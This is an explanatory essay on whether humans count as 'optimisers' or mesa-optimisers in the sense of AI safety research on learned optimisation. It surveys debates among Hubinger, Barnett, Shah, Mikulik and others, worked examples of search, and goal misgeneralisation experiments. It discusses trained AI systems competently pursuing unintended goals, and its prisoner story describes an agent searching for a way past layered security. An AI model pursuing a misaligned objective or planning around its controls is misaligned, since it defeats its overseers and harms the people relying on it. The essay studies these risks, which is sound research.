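# Are humans optimisers in the sense used for learned AI systems?

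## What does "optimiser" mean when it is said of a learned AI system?

In an influential definition from AI safety research, an optimiser is a system that internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed this definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because they worried that training could unintentionally turn an AI system into an optimiser, and that its objective might then differ from the one its makers intended. Their main example was evolution, which selects organisms for reproducing but produced humans, who pursue many other things. Several researchers have since denied that humans meet the definition. Whether they do depends partly on what its words mean and partly on how people choose, which psychologists and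 neuroscientists have long studied.

### Selecting a system by its score

In machine learning, the programmer supplies a way of scoring performance and leaves the rest to an automatic procedure, rather than spelling out what the program should do as in ordinary software. The system is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs fall short, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, and makes those changes. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats these steps, perhaps millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward the network receives for its actions, such as winning a game or getting out of a maze.

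Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, however the system computes it. It can do this in very different ways. A system that plays a board game could look up each move in an enormous table covering every position. It could use a bundle of heuristics, which are quick rules that yield an action or a rough value without examining consequences in full ("take the centre square if it is free"). Or it could work through the possible continuations at every turn and pick the move with the best result. The score depends only on the moves, so if all three methods play equally well, the score alone does not steer gradient descent towards any one of them, although the size and layout of the network may make one much easier to find than another.

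A network that works through continuations as it plays is searching through moves, much as gradient descent, during training, searched through settings of the network's parameters for ones that scored well.

### The parts of the definition

A car's route planner is a simple example that meets the definition, with routes as its candidates. Hubinger and colleagues allow almost anything to be a candidate, including outputs, policies, plans and strategies, so gradient descent also qualifies, with parameter settings as its candidates.

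Next, a process has to search the candidates and select the high scorers. The planner generates routes, discards the slow ones and keeps the best it has found, which need not be the best possible route. The 2019 definition doesn't specify how many candidates a system must consider, or how thoroughly, and rival accounts of search differ on this.

The planner's objective is travel time. An objective is the standard by which a system scores its candidates, and it is distinct from the signal used to train the system. For example, a company might have trained its planner on drivers' satisfaction ratings, while the planner compares candidates by travel time.

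Finally, the objective must be explicitly represented. The planner contains a quantity that stands for travel time and uses it to compare routes. If that quantity were replaced with distance, the same planner would choose different routes. A variable's name does not settle what the objective is. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host, Daniel Filan, put a deliberately awkward case to Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper. A bad programmer writes a maze program in which a variable named "utility" is higher for longer paths, but a function named "maximiser" actually minimises it. The program therefore finds the shortest path, though the names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the "utility" variable, since the program really minimises that variable.

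This definition is demanding but also slightly loose. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that nobody had a general, precise definition of "optimiser", and that it would be hard to tell with the tools of the time whether a given network was one.

### Bottle caps and livers

Defining optimisers by their effects would be easier, but Filan (2018) argued against such definitions in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Under them, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The counterexample, which Filan largely credits to the researcher Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water in the bottle would spill or evaporate, so the cap meets the definition even though it is only a rigid object that somebody shaped to keep the water in.

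Hubinger and colleagues adopted the example to illustrate their central distinction, between being optimised and being an optimiser. Somebody optimised the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't optimise anything. Similarly, gradient descent optimises an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier need not run any search of its own when it labels a photograph.

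Filan did not find the cap a very compelling counterexample, because someone who defines optimisers by their effects can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is the shorter description. The liver is harder to dismiss. It is complicated, its owner's bank balance would collapse without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make the owner much richer. Still, it does not search for ways to raise the balance, and it seems wrong to call it an optimiser of bank balances. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described optimisers whose presence does not raise the quantity they aim at. For example, a system might search diligently for ways to keep a room warm when a backup heater would have kept it just as warm.

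One commenter on Filan's post proposed a test that still looks only at behaviour, namely how wide a range of circumstances a system succeeds in. An ordinary bottle cap stays on the bottle in a narrow range of circumstances, whereas a superintelligent cap equipped to keep itself on would succeed in strange ones and against determined opponents. This test is better than simply comparing what happens with and without the system, but it requires somebody to put the system into those circumstances. Filan wanted a definition that one could check against an algorithm's code without running it, in large part to avoid running dangerous optimisers. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that allowed this.

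### Treating a system as if it had goals

One philosophical tradition describes systems without regard to their internal workings. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace the physics of its circuits, which would be hopeless in practice. One could follow its program step by step, which was already impractical for the best machines of the day. Or one could work out the best move for a player with the computer's information and the goal of winning, and expect that move. Dennett called this third approach, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it, the intentional stance. He stated explicitly that taking the stance does not commit anyone to the view that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and a repairman may take a different one towards the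 same machine.

The stance is very useful for predicting people, but under the 2019 definition that does not make them optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues have a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what a system does. Even a brick has one, if only the trivial goal of doing whatever bricks do. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the more interesting example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents looked as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they ran mostly on heuristics that training had selected because they won games, with little search and no coherent objective inside.

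In the interview, Filan asked why a system's internal workings should matter if its behaviour is so good, noting that gradient descent itself selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it does, and said this is the problem. Many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour in training, so we cannot tell from the behaviour which one training has found, and they may act very differently afterwards.

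### Two agents in a maze

Two agents can learn the same shortest route out of a maze in different ways. One stores the sequence of turns, while the other compares routes on a map and picks the shortest. As long as the maze doesn't change, they take the same path and earn the same score. If someone bricks up a corridor on that path, the first agent walks into the new wall, but the second finds a way round once its map shows the wall.

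Coping with a change is a useful but rough test for search, because some heuristics also cope with changes that would defeat a fixed list of turns. A walker who keeps one hand on the left-hand wall will get out of many unfamiliar mazes without comparing routes. Coping with a change is therefore good evidence of search only when the change defeats the rules that the agent might otherwise be using.

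Hubinger and colleagues used mazes to argue that training could favour an agent that uses a map to find its path over one that follows a fixed list of turns. For a long and complicated maze, a general method for finding paths is shorter to describe than a list of every turn. If the training procedure favours compact solutions, it might produce a system that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

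They also sketched a toy calculation. Suppose there are *N* different situations and each needs its own policy. Training has *P* bits of selecting to spend, where one bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. It can spend them on tuning answers in advance, in which case it must divide them among the *N* situations, or it can spend *f(x)* of them on building a system that does *x* bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The total effort that reaches each situation is then

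(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. To put invented numbers on it, say that a search worth 10 bits costs 200 bits to build. With 5 situations, the same 200 bits would have bought 40 bits of tuning for each, and stored answers win easily. With 1,000 situations they would have bought a fifth of a bit each, and the search is far the better purchase. The authors admit that the assumptions are questionable. Real situations overlap, for one thing, so that a single good heuristic can serve in thousands of them, and this weakens the case for search.

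### Base optimisers, mesa-optimisers and inner alignment

When training produces an optimiser, two optimisers are involved. The base optimiser is the process that selects the system, such as gradient descent. The mesa-optimiser is the selected system, if that system is itself an optimiser in the strict sense of the definition. "Risks from Learned Optimization" offers "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one level above. The term applies to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it, when the algorithm the network runs is a search.

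The base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser each have an objective, and these can differ. If every door in the training mazes is red, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, "reach a door" and "reach something red" pick out the same places. An agent with either objective would therefore earn the same reward in training. In new mazes with blue doors and assorted red objects, the agent may go to the doors, get lost as the agent with the stored turns would, or navigate expertly to the red objects. The last outcome concerned Hubinger and colleagues because the agent would still be skilled in the new setting but would use that skill to pursue an unintended goal. Inner alignment is the problem of bringing the mesa-optimiser's objective into line with the base optimiser's. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers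 wanted.

### How humans became the example

Evolution fits this vocabulary well, and an earlier term for roughly the same worry, "optimization daemons", came out of discussions about humans and evolution. In the 2019 version, evolution is the base optimiser and its objective is approximately inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on genes through an organism's own offspring or its relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. Humans do that too, but on this account their brains also run goal-directed searches, which lets them do things entirely new to evolution, such as building computers. Few people care about the frequency of their genes in the population, and some decide to have no children.

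The example is still in use. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses contraception and the human taste for sweet food to teach undergraduates about mesa-optimisers, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) keeps the 2019 vocabulary. There is now also a candidate mesa-optimiser from machine learning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced a learned planning process inside a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They presented it as proof that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist, but considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

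Contraception is weaker evidence than it seems that humans are mesa-optimisers. It shows that human behaviour has diverged from what evolution selected for, but the behaviour of a creature made entirely of heuristics could diverge just as badly. A fixed liking for sugar, for example, involves no planning but becomes harmful once sugar is cheap. Humans are mesa-optimisers only if their brains search through candidates and score them against a represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues asserted this more than they argued for it. In a footnote they called the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy", which they did not expect to survive intense scrutiny, and also "to some extent, an existence proof". The comparison could be a useful analogy even if humans fit the definition badly, but it can be an existence proof only if they fit it well.

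Filan asked Hubinger about this on AXRP, pointing out that people spend much of the day on something like autopilot, jumping at loud noises or following their calendars. Hubinger replied that people can't run a large search before every muscle movement, but that they clearly do search and plan at least sometimes, perhaps mainly when they revise the heuristics they live by the rest of the time. Hubinger therefore considered humans mesa-optimisers "of a form", but "relatively non-central" ones, and would not want to use them as the first example.

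## Why do researchers disagree about whether humans fit the definition?

Rice, Bensinger and Bloom state, without Hubinger's hesitation, that humans are optimisers and therefore mesa-optimisers of natural selection. Their page, *Mesa-Optimization*, is the reference entry on the topic at the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Matthew Barnett rejected this view in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), about six months after the definition appeared. Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik, who had both helped write the definition, replied to his post, and most of the arguments on either side come from that exchange or from others close to it.

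### The case that humans do not qualify

Barnett's main reason was that people do most of their optimising implicitly. They seldom list possible actions and score them when they walk around, look for food, talk to one another or do their jobs. Barnett thought that when the brain does decide between alternatives, it usually considers three or four at most. Heuristics therefore do most of the selecting, because they rule out all the other possible actions before the comparison starts.

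Barnett cited no measurements for "three or four", but a small number would matter if selection is counted in bits, as Hubinger and colleagues counted it. If there were a million ways to spend a free evening, settling on one would take about 20 bits of selection, since halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one. A person who thought of four and picked the best would do 2 bits of that selection, and whatever brought those four to mind would do the other 18.

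One possible answer is that choices come in sequences. Four options at each of ten steps make about a million different plans, so someone who chose by comparing whole plans would do all 20 bits of selection by search. But nobody compares a million plans, and a person who settles each step before thinking about the next considers only 40 options. How much searching a person does therefore depends not only on how many options they consider at once, but also on how far ahead they look and how they decide what to ignore.

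Barnett also doubted the other half of the definition, seeing little reason to think that the brain compares even those few alternatives against an explicit objective. To show how easily an observer could get this wrong, Barnett imagined an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Chests and Keys, a maze game Barnett designed. The agent is a small feedforward network, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. It earns its reward by opening chests, for which it needs keys, and "go to the nearest key" is a good stand-in for what the reward measures.

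Such a network doesn't need a map or a way to compare routes. It could move towards a key when one is in view and along the wall when none is. An observer would probably think that it searches internally and prefers more keys to fewer. But according to Barnett, the only selection inside it happens at the end, when it scores each possible move and takes the one with the highest score. Yet the network could still fail in just the way that worried Hubinger and colleagues. In a maze with plenty of keys and hardly any chests, it would skilfully go on collecting more keys than it could use.

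Barnett therefore distinguished two reasons for calling something an optimiser. We may know that it searches internally, or we may take Dennett's intentional stance towards it because we don't know how it works. Barnett suspected that we call humans optimisers because we lack a better model, and that the description will fail as we learn what the brain does in particular cases.

The imaginary agent is a good reason not to infer search from purposeful behaviour, but Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted that. The example doesn't show that people resemble the agent, which would take evidence about people. Barnett admitted that the point was vague and hard to see in the human case.

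### Plots, debts and logic puzzles

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to discussions of AI safety, replied under Barnett's post that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served their objective. Dai asked whether Barnett could name any humans who had been highly dangerous without doing that. Barnett conceded part of the point. Listing every possible action in a spreadsheet, entering the cost of each and choosing the cheapest would certainly count as this kind of search, and terrorist organisations may often deliberate in a similar way. But Barnett's claim was about more typical human action.

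Another commenter gave the more ordinary example of a person trying to get out of debt, who may well list what they could sell, cancel or pay off first and work out which combination clears the debt soonest. Barnett replied that very little human optimisation is like this, so anyone who models people as maximising some explicit quantity will make predictable mistakes. Barnett imagined evolution trying to keep humans faithful to genetic fitness. If evolution assumed that humans optimise for one thing, its precautions would fail rather easily, because what people do depends on the details of how they make decisions.

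Wei Dai also questioned whether one can simply set the heuristics aside. If the brain keeps training its heuristics on the results of its comparisons, then comparison is the most important part of the system even when heuristics make most of the individual decisions. Barnett agreed that a criterion that trained the heuristics would be a bit like an objective, but said it would not be an explicit one. The two then disagreed about what "explicit" means.

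The most everyday example comes from a separate exchange between Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and a commenter who had watched a child play logic puzzles. At the start of a new game, the child made a lot of random attempts, backing up whenever one failed. With practice she recognised the solutions earlier, and sometimes saw them at once. When the puzzles became harder, her intuitions stopped working and she went back to trial and error. The commenter, who often did the same trial and error mentally, thought this was plainly search.

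Shah had said that humans learn well without search, "depending on how loose you are" with the word. When presented with the puzzles, Shah agreed that somebody who knows the rules of a game can simulate moves and their consequences, and that this seems like search. But in most situations, such as a job interview or a marriage, people have no such model, because they don't know the rules the way the child knew the rules of her puzzle.

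In the same exchange, Shah made the stronger claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. A commenter replied with an artificial game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a standard cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. The game can go only 1,024 ways, so a computer can easily search them all, but the scrambling leaves no visible pattern for a heuristic to exploit. Shah accepted the example and narrowed the claim substantially, to "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of those. If some tasks do reward search, then how much searching humans do depends partly on how often they face such tasks.

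Barnett and Hubinger agree about more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Barnett accepts that people sometimes deliberate in a way that counts, and Hubinger accepts that they don't do it most of the time. The definition sets no minimum for how much of a person's behaviour must involve search. Someone who searches on Sunday evenings and acts from habit for the rest of the week meets the search requirement on Sunday evenings, though this leaves open what to call the person as a whole. The other requirement, an explicit objective, is harder to concede because Barnett doubted that people have one even while they are comparing options.

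### Does changing one's mind count against it?

Shah mainly doubts that humans have the kind of objective the definition requires. In December 2019, Shah summarised Barnett's post in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, and strongly agreed with it. Barnett had written the post straight after a conversation with Shah, as Shah pointed out, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. According to the summary, humans fail the definition because presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective that we then try to maximise.

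In the exchange about logic puzzles, Shah had added that humans do not seem to have a single objective. Even people who think about the subject professionally are unsure what their real goal is, and most others never ask. People also seem to change their objectives. Someone may want a family, then decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. Shah expected advanced AI systems to be similar. They would be broadly capable, even in unfamiliar areas, but would not divide cleanly into an objective and a set of capabilities. In a new situation, there would be no single obvious thing that such a system was optimising for.

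A system can have different goals at different times and still be an optimiser. A route planner, for example, might minimise travel time in the morning and fuel in the afternoon. On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked whether a person who plans to play the board game Go, and then plans moves within the game, has become an optimiser inside an optimiser. Hubinger thought not, because the person is probably using the same machinery for both and is therefore one optimiser with different objectives at different moments. Hubinger did not claim to know what human objectives are, but held that people have goals in a mechanistic sense, because they look at possible strategies and choose those with the properties they want.

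A search that changes its own objective poses a bigger problem for the definition. Hubinger raised this possibility in the discussion under Barnett's follow-up post, *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020). Hubinger thought an objective that merely switches between a few fixed cases would be easy enough to understand. The worrying case is a system whose objective and optimisation depend on each other in a feedback loop, possibly many layers deep, and Hubinger thought humans seem to be like that. The robust abilities of such a system would still come from search.

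In Shah's example, a person gives up on a family because public service would be more fulfilling. We could say that their objective changed, or that fulfilment was the objective all along and a family and a career in public service were two possible ways to achieve it. But if the person later decides that fulfilment is overrated, the second interpretation needs a still more general standard, and if we keep going we arrive at "whatever the person ends up preferring". Even a brick has a behavioural objective of that kind, so it can't be what makes anybody an optimiser. A defender of the human example therefore has to find a standard that the person was actually using at the time.

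Some of the disagreement is also about what "mesa-optimiser" means. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter that expresses agreement with Barnett includes Shah's remark, in an entry about the size of neural networks, that humans "should count as mesa optimizers". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah doubted that future AI systems would divide into an objective and a model of the world. Yet Shah also guessed, very uncertainly, that if human-level AI arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques, there was about a 70% chance that it would be a mesa-optimiser. These statements are consistent only if Shah sometimes used the term for anything that competently pursues its own aims, as humans obviously do, and sometimes in the stricter sense that Hubinger and colleagues defined.

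### Positions in between

Others have tried to describe the mixture in humans without classifying them as optimisers or non-optimisers. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith contrasts clean and messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed mind has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing goals, which includes a model of the world and an ability to reason about means and ends, so the goal could be replaced without changing the engine. In a messy one, purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, with no clear boundary between goals and abilities. Carlsmith does not find the distinction fully clear. He treats it as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are "somewhere in the middle".

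One argument that humans fit the definition cleanly is that a person can reason about how to do almost any new task from a description, and often does it decently on the first try. We could not tell Barnett's key-collecting network to leave the keys alone and count the chests; we would have to retrain it.

People can take on a new goal and produce a plan for it. This flexibility is the best evidence that they meet the definition, since a mind that can do this must have some way of relating plans to goals. It isn't proof, because a large stock of general heuristics might produce much of the same flexibility.

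Some human behaviour is messier and involves no explicit reasoning. People reach for a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to, a financial trader relies on instinct, and an honest person doesn't usually calculate whether honesty will benefit them. Carlsmith notes that acting this way often works better. A trader with the right rules of thumb for the bond market will often beat one who reasons about every trade, though the same rules might fail badly in cryptocurrency. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied environments, and heuristics are more useful when speed matters in familiar ones, so we should expect any mind with limited resources to use both.

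Carlsmith also gives an example in which goals and abilities are hard to separate. Two equally fit and intelligent people apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while the other is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. The animal lover has a strong reason to do the job well but will probably do it worse, being gentler with the animals and distracted by horror. If people's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of their minds, the animal lover could adopt the goal of doing the job efficiently without compassion getting in the way. But Carlsmith points out that spies often work well for governments they despise, so people can evidently set a goal aside, though not always or completely.

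Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the mind differently. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), he describes evolution as first installing behaviours directly, such as growing towards light, and later installing drives, such as hunger, which leave the animal to work out how to satisfy them. A hungry person might open a fridge and eat a slice of cheese, for example, though evolution did not install that behaviour. His post *Willpower, Human and Machine* adds a planning module that makes long-term plans for abstract goals and competes with older instincts for control of what the person does. The winner depends on built-in rules and on how well each has been rewarded in the past, and willpower is how this contest feels to the planning module. Alexander says he does not know how true this account is.

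If it is roughly true, a person contains an optimiser, which is a weaker claim than saying the person is one. The commenter who brought up debt had suggested something similar, that the mind might have "subagents", some of which are mesa-optimisers. In *ricraz's shortform*, Richard Ngo proposes a version in which heuristics combine into subagents and these into larger ones, each level more goal-directed than the one below. No single module would then do the planning. Hubinger and colleagues apply their term to a whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it, so in either case it matters how much of the person's behaviour the searching part controls.

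### Is one hour of planning a day enough?

The same commenter put this question to Barnett with a story about a prison architect and three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape and spends every free moment inventing ways to do it. She eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her break out. Carol reads, works and socializes. She would walk through an open door if she came across one, but she isn't looking for one.

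Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. He spends about half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds at various points in the day. He spends the other half sitting in his cell before bed, thinking hard about how to get out.

Bob resembles Carol in most respects. They do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time, and both are believable people, whereas Alice is close to a cartoon. For the architect, however, Bob belongs with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is one in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Alice and Bob will look for a situation in which all five layers fail at once, such as a fire drill during a change of guards, so the calculation does not apply to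 them. Alice will find a good plan sooner than Bob, but this is only a difference of degree.

The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimisation for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it. This seems right for the search requirement. Bob spends half an hour searching, about 2% of his day, but the plan he settles on at night determines which corridor he walks down in the morning. Counting the hours people spend searching would understate how much it matters. A better measure would be how much of their later behaviour depends on what they decided while searching.

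The story is limited as evidence because it doesn't specify what Bob does when he thinks "hard and creatively" about escape. He might compare complete plans by their chance of success, or he might start with one idea that occurred to him and fix flaws as he notices them. Either method would make him dangerous, but only comparing plans is clearly a search in the sense of the definition. The test is also easy to pass. Leaving aside the part about a misaligned goal, Carol would pass it if she spent ten minutes choosing her next book. Nearly every adult would then be an optimiser some of the time, and Bob would differ from Carol in what he optimises for.

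### What depends on the answer

Shah replied that the argument for worrying about Bob requires only that a system's capabilities could carry over to new situations while its objective does not, so it never needed the strict definition. On his account, the objective may be only what an observer would infer by taking the intentional stance. Mikulik's collected comments and replies include an earlier discussion of Chests and Keys, in which Shah asked bluntly why it should matter whether the agent performs some kind of search internally.

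Barnett's own proposal was to drop the reference to optimisers and speak of malign generalisation. This happens when people train a system on one objective and, once in use, it brings about something so bad that they would have preferred it to fail completely. Barnett took the term from the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who in turn credited a post by Paul Christiano. Shah then separated three claims about a trained system, from the most general to the most specific:

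- The system generalises in some bad way, of whatever kind.
- It generalises badly in such a way that it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the one used to train it.
- It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit objective.

Humans are a reasonable example of the middle claim, however their minds work internally, because they competently pursue their own ends rather than those for which evolution selected them. Only the most specific claim requires humans to be optimisers in the strict sense. Shah worried mostly about the middle claim, but thought that people who read Hubinger and colleagues came away worrying about the most specific one. Those readers might be too reassured by a safety method that works only against systems with a neat internal search.

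Mikulik, who helped write the definition, largely agreed. Mikulik was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but distinguished it from the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that trained it. Humans are not a counterexample to this second claim, which assumes only that we can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that selected the system. We can do that even from the intentional stance. Mikulik admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" for this looser idea, though strictly speaking that was "sinful".

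Wei Dai had asked for a realistic case of malign generalisation without an optimiser, and Barnett's follow-up tried to supply one. An agent is trained to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red, and learns fixed rules for firing its thrusters based on where the red ground is. When the agent is deployed, the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so it steers competently into the crater. Hubinger thought that simple agents might behave like this but, while quite uncertain, expected that abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would probably need optimisation.

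A later experiment gives the middle claim firmer support. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained alongside an "expert", which visited a set of coloured spheres in the correct order, and learned to copy the expert's path. The researchers then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner, which does not require search, and kept collecting negative rewards. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An observer can tell from the behaviour alone that the agent has lost its competence in the upside-down world, but is competently doing the wrong thing with the anti-expert.

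One can worry about AI systems with unintended goals without deciding whether humans are optimisers, but the answer matters more for choosing how to address the problem. If a dangerous system has a search process and a separate objective, researchers might be able to find the objective inside the network and check it before anyone uses the system. Hubinger hoped for something like this, and suspected that the models most worth worrying about search internally at least as much as humans do. Shah doubted that the method would work on a system like Bob, and Barnett warned that looking for an explicit objective would be very hard if the network had none.

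Humans also matter here as evidence about AI. On AXRP, Hubinger called them the only example we have of a highly intelligent system produced by a training process. If their goals turn out to be thoroughly mixed up with their abilities, that is some reason to expect the same of capable AI systems, though not a strong one, because evolution and gradient descent work differently. Shah went further, arguing that if "mesa-optimiser" fails as a description of humans, it can't be the right way to think about the problem, and researchers should fall back on malign generalisation until they have something better. Mikulik thought this gave up too much. Talking about optimisation may require more theory than we have, but talking about goals does not, and human goals are more than an observer's way of making predictions. People experience them directly, and neuroscientists can study the brain processes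 that play the role of goals.

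## What must a process do to count as search?

AI researchers use the word "search" in several ways, some of which exclude much of what people do when they plan. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happens in Bob's head while he plans his escape and still disagree about whether he is searching. The differences are easiest to see in a problem with few enough possible solutions to count.

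Suppose Ruth has four errands in a fixed order: the bank, the post office, the chemist and finally the grocer, so that the food stays cold. The old town, the station and the harbour are three districts, each ten minutes' walk from the other two, and each has every shop she needs. A bus will drop her in any district at the start and collect her from any district at the end. She knows how many minutes she would have to queue in each place:

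| | Old town | Station | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Post office | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Chemist | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Grocer | 30 | 15 | 5 |

With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *K*ᴺ possible sequences, so four errands that can each be done in any of three districts give 3⁴ = 81 routes. The quickest takes 35 minutes. Ruth goes to the bank and the post office in the old town, then walks to the harbour and finishes her errands there.

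She might simply know this route, having followed it every week for years. In that case she compares nothing.

She could also time all 81 routes. If she builds them up one errand at a time, she has to work out 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 running totals. She can avoid most of that work by pruning, which means dropping any partial route that already takes as long as the best complete route so far. For example, a route that starts at the harbour bank and continues to the old town's post office takes 35 minutes with two errands to go, so she can ignore all nine ways of finishing it. If she prunes and always follows the quickest option first, she works out 27 running totals and times only six complete routes.

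Another method splits the problem into subproblems. Ruth first works out the quickest way to get as far as each of the three post offices. She needs only those three results to find the quickest way to get as far as each chemist, and then does the same for the grocers. This takes 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 running totals. Pruning did slightly better with these queues, but the work in this method grows much more slowly as errands are added. With ten errands, she would need only 84 totals to cover 59,049 routes.

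Or she could start with an easier problem by ignoring the walking and picking the shortest queue for each errand. That takes her to the old town twice, then the station, then the harbour. With walking included, the route takes 40 minutes. She notices that going to the station saves five minutes at the chemist but adds ten minutes of walking, so she moves the chemist to the harbour and gets 35. She has looked at 12 queues and timed two complete routes. The method finds the best route here, but it isn't guaranteed to.

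Ruth's stored route may well have come from an earlier search, by her or by a neighbour she copied. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls this amortised optimisation. Effort spent in advance produces a mapping from situations to good answers, which then takes very little effort to use. Direct optimisation works out an answer when the situation arises. The two are often combined. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses what it learned in training to pick out promising moves, then searches among them. But the two fail differently, as the agents in the maze did. If the harbour grocer closes down, the stored route still takes Ruth to its locked door, while direct optimisation would not.

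### Selection and control

Abram Demski, whose bottle cap example Filan had used, wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. He thought "optimiser" covered two different things. A selection process can try any candidate, find out how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process follows a single course and uses feedback to steer it. It can't go back, so every step matters. Ruth is selecting when she uses her table of queues at home. If she went into town without the table and walked on whenever a queue looked long, she would be controlling.

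A thermostat is a simple controller that measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. It represents its target explicitly, but it never evaluates alternative actions, so it lacks the search that the 2019 definition requires.

A heat-seeking missile is more sophisticated and may contain a simple model of where its target is. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but supposed that the missile calculates its turns from a formula instead of trying out different turns in the model. If so, it has a goal and a model of the world but still isn't an optimiser in the strict sense. Demski doubted that the definition should exclude such things, since plants, which are like very complex thermostats, also achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings.

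A chess program uses both control and selection. It can't take back a move in a real game, so over the course of the game it is a controller. Before each move, it evaluates many possible moves, which is selection. Demski described using selection inside a controller as the best way we know to build a powerful one. Anyone who plans and then acts would have the same structure. Evidence that people steer by feedback therefore doesn't rule out that they are optimisers, because they may use selection to decide what to do.

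Selection can also contain control. An efficient search has to choose which candidate to look at next, and each wrong choice wastes effort. Ruth made this kind of choice when she followed the quickest option first.

Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise and found exceptions to each. Perfect feedback on every candidate doesn't separate the two, because a chess program only estimates how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. The idea that only the end result matters in selection doesn't fit evolution well, though evolution is a selection process. Demski ended up "somewhat confused", and suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

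Rubi Hudson illustrates this weakness in *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), noting that we could describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". But an ordinary thermostat doesn't work out how warm the room would be under each option and compare the results. The thermometer reading directly determines which option it takes. Under the strict definition, the lack of a comparison matters more than the number of options.

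### Running to catch a ball

People also do some difficult things by control alone. When a batter hits a high ball, a fielder has a few seconds to reach the place where it will land. The fielder might predict the landing point or use a much simpler rule.

Suppose the ball stays up for four seconds and covers 15 metres of ground each second, so it lands 60 metres from the batter. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, its height after one, two and three seconds is 15, 20 and 15 metres. Its distance along the ground from a fielder standing at the landing point is 45, 30 and 15 metres at those times. The height divided by this distance is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up. It comes to 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it rises by 1/3 every second.

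This holds for any such ball. If the flight lasts *T* seconds, the height at time *t* is (*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*), where *g* is gravity, and the distance along the ground is *u* × (*T* − *t*), where *u* is the ball's speed over the ground. Dividing one by the other cancels the (*T* − *t*) and leaves

tan α = *g* *t* / 2*u*

which grows steadily with time. A fielder 15 metres too close to the batter would instead see the tangent climb faster and faster, from 1/2 to 4/3, and would have the ball directly overhead after three seconds. For one standing 15 metres too deep, the climb would slow down: 0.25, 0.44, 0.50. The fielder therefore only has to run back when the climb speeds up and forward when it slows. Nobody needs to know *g*, *u* or *T*.

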